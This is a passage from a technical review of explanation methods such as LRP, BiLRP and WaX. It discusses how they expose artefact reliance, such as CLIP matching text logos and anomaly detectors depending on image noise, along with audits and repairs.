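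A setting $\eta$ moves the reference point for measuring contributions along the line from the origin ($\eta=0$) to the midpoint ($\eta=1$). Intermediate values worked best in the reported experiments. Moving the reference point away from the midpoint assumes centred data, and the contributions generally no longer sum exactly to the score. In the example, where the data aren't centred, measuring from the origin would give contributions of −18 and −8, which sum to −26, although the score is 7.

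The explanation takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the classifier. SHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling. Bley and colleagues tested their explanation method on 11 data sets by replacing features with plausible values in order of relevance. The test score ranges from −1 to 1 and is lower when the predicted class changes sooner.

| Data and model | Occlusion | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
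| Breast images, SVM | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 |
| Wine quality, SVM | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| Catalysts, SVM | −0.186 | −0.040 | −0.116 |
| Breast images, nearest neighbours | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| Chest images, nearest neighbours | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
| Car ratings, nearest neighbours | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 |

LRP had the best result in 6 of 11 cases for SVMs and 9 of 11 for nearest neighbours. Its large leads on images are partly due to the limits of the other methods. SHAP used only 10 random removal orders, which is very few for images with hundreds of pixels, and removing a single feature rarely changes a vote among neighbours. The results were much closer on the tables with few features.

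In an ablation on the SVMs, Gradient × Input did better on $g$ than on $f$ for every data set, without any special propagation rule. Changing the score from $f$ to $g$ therefore accounts for part of the method's gain.

### Distances between whole data sets

The Wasserstein distance compares two data sets, such as measurements from two hospitals. It finds the cheapest way to match the points of one set with those of the other and then combines the distances between matched points. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, write the result as a two-layer network:

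$$z_{kl} = \lVert x_k-y_l\rVert, \qquad W = \Big(\sum_{k,l}\pi_{kl}\,z_{kl}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The weight $\pi_{kl}$ is the share of the data that the optimal matching moves between $x_k$ and $y_l$, and a larger $p$ gives long moves more influence. The WaX method holds the matching constant in the backward pass. For $p=2$ and Euclidean distance, it divides $W$ among the pairs in proportion to $\pi_{kl}z_{kl}^2$, then divides each pair's relevance among the features with the squared-distance rule. The scores add up to $W$.

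Suppose two pairs have equal weight, and one differs by 3 in only the first feature while the other differs by 4 in only the second. Then $W = \sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$, and the features receive relevance scores of 1.27 and 2.26. The more distant pair receives more relevance because the sum depends mostly on large distances. In the anomaly detector, the nearer training point received more because a soft minimum depends mostly on small distances.

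Naumann and colleagues compared the distance using only the top-ranked features with the distance after removing those features. For $p=2$ and Euclidean distance, WaX scored 0.96 on crime data and occlusion scored 0.91, but WaX's lead on the other five data sets was at most 0.01. The practical advantage of WaX is speed, since occlusion must solve the matching problem again for every feature.

They also used sensor readings from two times of day, hid which readings came from the same day, and checked whether WaX could recover how much each sensor had changed. WaX worked well on air-quality data, where its cosine similarity to the true changes reached up to 0.95. On electricity data, WaX with the optimal matching was less accurate than giving every feature the same relevance, for all six time gaps. A version that matched every point equally with every other did better on electricity but worse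 on air quality. WaX ranks first on both data sets only if one picks the better version for each, which a user can't do without knowing the true changes.

Naumann and colleagues used the scores to choose which features to discard before applying a nearest-neighbour classifier to photographs from a different source. They adjusted each feature's relevance for its variability, so that features with useful variation within a source were less likely to be discarded. Discarding the top-ranked features raised the classifier's accuracy on the new source.

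## Using the explanations to find unsupervised models that rely on artefacts

An artefact is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the available data but has nothing to do with it, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that classifiers can rely on artefacts unnoticed because the test images often contain the same artefacts as the training images. One can check for this by testing the classifier on labelled images from another source and seeing whether its accuracy falls. This check doesn't work for a model trained without labels, because it has no task accuracy to measure. If such a model rates two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar, the result looks correct whether the model compared the lungs or the marks.

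The flaw also passes to systems built on the model. PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images built on CLIP, inherited its reliance on text in pictures. For this reason, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes models like CLIP as a single point of failure.

### Comparing heat maps with marked defects

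In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues used LRP to check three anomaly detectors: KDE, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. They ran the checks on two image collections in which they knew where each anomaly was. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as added stripes. MVTec contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, with the defects marked pixel by pixel.

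For each category, they computed

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}.$$

Detection accuracy is the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous image above a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heat map, without negative scores, and the map of the marked pixels. The table shows the highest Clever Hans score for each detector on MVTec, and a second score for KDE. Subtracting the score from the detection accuracy gives the explanation accuracy.

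| Detector | Category | Detection | Explanation | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| KDE | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |

On MNIST-C, the highest scores ranged from 31.9 for KDE to 59.7 for the deep model.

A detector can score high without being right for the wrong reason. A useless detector with a detection accuracy of 50 would also score 50 if its heat map missed the defect entirely, so the zipper result mostly reflects weak detection. The score also penalises incomplete heat maps. If all the relevance lies inside the defect but covers only a tenth of it evenly, the cosine is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, the same as for KDE on wood.

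Telling these cases apart therefore requires looking at individual pictures. In a photograph of wood with small holes, KDE's relevance fell mostly on the grain. The autoencoder correctly flagged a bottle with a large contamination in the centre, but it did so because of fine details near the rim. The deep model flagged an open zipper mainly because of the edge between the fabric and the white background.

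Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the effect is widespread, and each detector showed it in some categories. But they report only the three highest scores per detector and data set, not how many correct detections relied on the wrong pixels, so we can't tell from the study how common the problem is.

### Why the detectors use the wrong pixels

The three detectors failed in different ways on the same data, which suggests that their structure is at fault. For KDE, the cause is that distances in high-dimensional data tend to become similar. The soft minimum over the training points then behaves like an average, and the average squared distance is

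$$\frac1N\sum_j \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2 = \lVert x-\bar u\rVert^2 + \text{const.},$$

where $\bar u$ is the mean of the training images. KDE ends up measuring the difference from an average picture. No piece of wood has the average grain, so the grain outweighs a few small holes. This approximation also depends on the kernel's width, because a narrow enough kernel still singles out the nearest training images.

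The autoencoder reconstructed the contamination in the bottle better than some normal details near the rim, so the rim had larger reconstruction errors. The deep model uses features from a network trained to classify images, which learns to ignore many variations, and these may include the ones that make up a defect.

As a remedy, Kauffmann and colleagues standardised the three detectors' scores and averaged them. On its own, the deep model detected defects best, with a mean of 88 over the MVTec categories, compared with 64 for KDE and 63 for the autoencoder. The combined model detected somewhat fewer defects than the deep model but had a lower Clever Hans score, and they ranked it first when they considered both measures. They expected it to generalise better but didn't test it under new conditions.

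### What image representations match on

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested unsupervised models under changed conditions. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint. Kauffmann and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 from PubMedCLIP's representation of chest X-rays. Most of the negative images came from one hospital's archive, which predates the pandemic. All the positive images and a few negative ones came from a mixed collection on GitHub.

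The classifier reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the hospital's images, but it misclassified 40% of the GitHub negatives as positive. BiLRP, which divides a similarity score among pairs of features, attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive images to text-like annotations that appeared in both. LRP on the classifier showed that it also used annotations as evidence against COVID-19, especially a mark in the upper right corner of the hospital's images. GitHub negatives lack this mark, which would explain why the classifier often misclassified them.

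The 40% is based on only 25 images, 10 of which counted towards it, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. The two sources also differ in ways other than their annotations.

The next experiments compared CLIP and two models trained on images alone, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, with a fourth model trained with labels. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each model's representation to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

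For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP matched a text logo in the corner of both, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three models matched the people holding the fish, with CLIP relying on faces and the other two on bodies. The supervised model focused on the trucks and the fish.

They then added a similar logo to all 400 truck test pictures and separately tested the fish pictures with and without people. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

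| Representation | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing because the logo lowered accuracy only for CLIP, the model whose explanations had highlighted it. With the logo present, 55% of CLIP's errors were pictures labelled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

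The fish result is harder to interpret. Every model did worse on both the pictures with people and those without than on the full test set, which couldn't happen if the two groups were simply the full set divided in two. Kauffmann and colleagues reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer predicted the species, which probably explains some of the fall. Only BarlowTwins did clearly worse with people than without. The errors are some further evidence that people affected the predictions. When SimCLR and BarlowTwins misclassified a fish, they chose one of the six species most often photographed with people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the supervised model. CLIP's focus on faces barely reduced its accuracy.

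Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the training methods. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to give two crops of the same picture similar representations, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text and faces are useful for this. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them by retraining the models with other crops or captions. CLIP also learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method.

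### Detectors that depend on image noise

For anomaly detection, the 2024 study used D2Neighbors, which scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared pixel distances to the normal training images. Its F1 scores were above 0.9 on five MVTec categories. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, and a perfect score is 1.

The heat maps fell mostly on the defects, but part of the relevance was scattered over the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a "virtual layer" that converts the picture into frequencies and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to coarse and fine patterns separately. If $v_k$ is the pattern for frequency $k$ and $R_j$ is the relevance of training picture $u_j$, the frequency receives

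$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{\big(v_k^\top (x-u_j)\big)^2}{\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}\,R_j.$$

If a two-pixel picture differs from a training picture by 3 in one pixel and 1 in the other, the squared distance between the pictures is 10. The shared change in brightness accounts for 8 of this, and the change in contrast between the pixels accounts for 2.

In the real pictures, the defects mostly affected the middle frequencies. Much of the stray relevance came from high-frequency detail such as wood grain, specks on pills and individual toothbrush bristles. If the detector depended on this detail, smoothing the pictures should make it miss defects.

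Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing how the software shrinks the photographs. The new method smooths away fine noise that the old one kept, which most people would consider an improvement. After the change, D2Neighbors missed 26% of the defective items instead of 4%. To fix this, they built a blur into the detectors before training. The table gives the F1 scores. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, compares features from a pretrained network.

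| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old, with blur | New, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The choice of distance determines how much weight faint, widespread noise gets. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 10 and noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1 each. With absolute differences, the defect contributes 10 and the noise 100. With squares, the defect contributes 100 and the noise 10, and with fourth powers, the defect contributes 10,000 and the noise 0.1.

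Some of the fall in performance may come from the alarm threshold. Smoother pictures have lower anomaly scores, so defective items can score below a threshold set on the old pictures. Resetting the threshold with pictures from the new process might recover part of the loss. The blur is still a good repair for these five categories, but it could hide very fine defects, such as hairline cracks.

### Repairing the representation

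For CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Removing five raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% and left accuracy on the original pictures at 85.2%. Removing 20 instead gave 81.2% on both. It would be better to choose how many maps to remove using separate pictures, because a difference of a few points is only a dozen or so of the 400 test images. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repair for PubMedCLIP or the fish classifiers.

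They argue for repairing the representation itself, since otherwise every new classifier built on it needs its own repair. However, whether a feature is an artefact depends on the task. Text is misleading when recognising trucks but essential when reading road signs. They tested the repaired CLIP only on trucks. If users need different features, repairing each classifier may be safer.

### The audit procedure

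The truck and resizing experiments suggest a procedure for auditing other models:

1. **Explain many cases.** Include pairs or anomalies that the model got right, since a Clever Hans effect hides among the correct results. This step needs no labels and no record of where the data came from.
2. **Form a hypothesis that could fail.** "CLIP uses the logo" predicts that adding logos will produce more garbage trucks.
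3. **Change only the suspected feature.** Add it to every picture, remove it or smooth it away. Selecting pictures that happen to contain it is weaker, because they may differ in other ways.
4. **Measure again, and compare with a model that doesn't seem to use the feature.** Check which errors increase as well as how many.
5. **Repair the model and repeat both measurements.** A repair should restore performance under the new conditions without lowering it under the old ones.

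The first step is hard to automate. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect one group at a time. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with image classifiers when the features were complex or pictures without the artefact were very rare. They also found that validation data often contained too few artefact-free pictures to choose a repair's settings reliably.

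### Whether the heat maps could mislead

An artefact highlighted by an explanation may be conspicuous but unimportant to the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless for telling them apart. In the third, the training images had no watermarks.

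The first group of networks relied on the watermark. Their detection score (area under the ROC curve) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. But on watermarked test pictures, all five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average relevance in all three groups. Across the first two groups, the presence of the watermark explained 70% of the variation in LRP-epsilon's scores for that area, and its usefulness in training explained 3%.

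Some of this relevance may be justified. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark affected their outputs. The relevance is harder to justify for the second group, whose accuracy hardly changed with or without the watermark. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

The reference point seems to matter here as well. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, LRP-epsilon gave the bright watermark less relevance than it gave the same area without the watermark. The pictures looked the same, but the watermark's pixel values were now close to zero, the value from which LRP-epsilon implicitly measures contributions.

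They tested supervised classifiers, not BiLRP, but BiLRP may have the same weakness because it consists of ordinary LRP passes. This objection does not undermine the truck result, because the logo was equally conspicuous to every model, yet only CLIP's explanations highlighted it and adding it harmed only CLIP's performance. The resizing test similarly supports the explanation of D2Neighbors, though the question of the threshold remains.

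The X-ray case has no such support. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't remove the annotations or copy them onto other images. If painting over the annotations left the similarities and the false alarms unchanged, their explanation would be wrong. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a related experiment by Haynes and colleagues, in which covering the lungs didn't affect COVID-19 classification for some models. The experiment shows that those models didn't need the lungs, but it doesn't show which artefact they used instead, and it didn't involve PubMedCLIP.

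### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no independent replication of these experiments, but researchers have found a similar problem in models for tissue images. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models and found that all of them strongly represented an image's medical centre. Biological features outweighed the centre in only one model, and only slightly. Errors in classifying cancer types were due to images of other types from the same centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared 20 models and found that its measure of this weakness closely tracked shortcut learning in the classifiers built on them.

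These studies support the claim that artefacts pass from a representation to the systems built on it. The researchers didn't need heat maps because they already suspected that the medical centre was the source of the artefact and had records of it. Explanations are more useful when nobody knows which artefact to look for.

Several groups are now repairing the representations. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) does this by fine-tuning ten models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains models on matching pieces of tissue recorded with different stains and scanners, which requires no diagnostic labels.

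Another option is to clean the training data. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, added a watermark to every handwritten "6" in a training set and trained a classifier on it. They split the images into small strokes and patterns, used relevance scores to find those that overlapped most with the watermark, removed them and trained a new classifier. For all three kinds of watermark, the new classifier's best accuracy on test digits where the watermark no longer predicted the class was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a classifier trained on clean data. However, the researchers gave the method each watermark's location, and the classifier was supervised. The experiment shows that removing a known artefact can work, but it doesn't test whether the explanations would have led anyone to find it.
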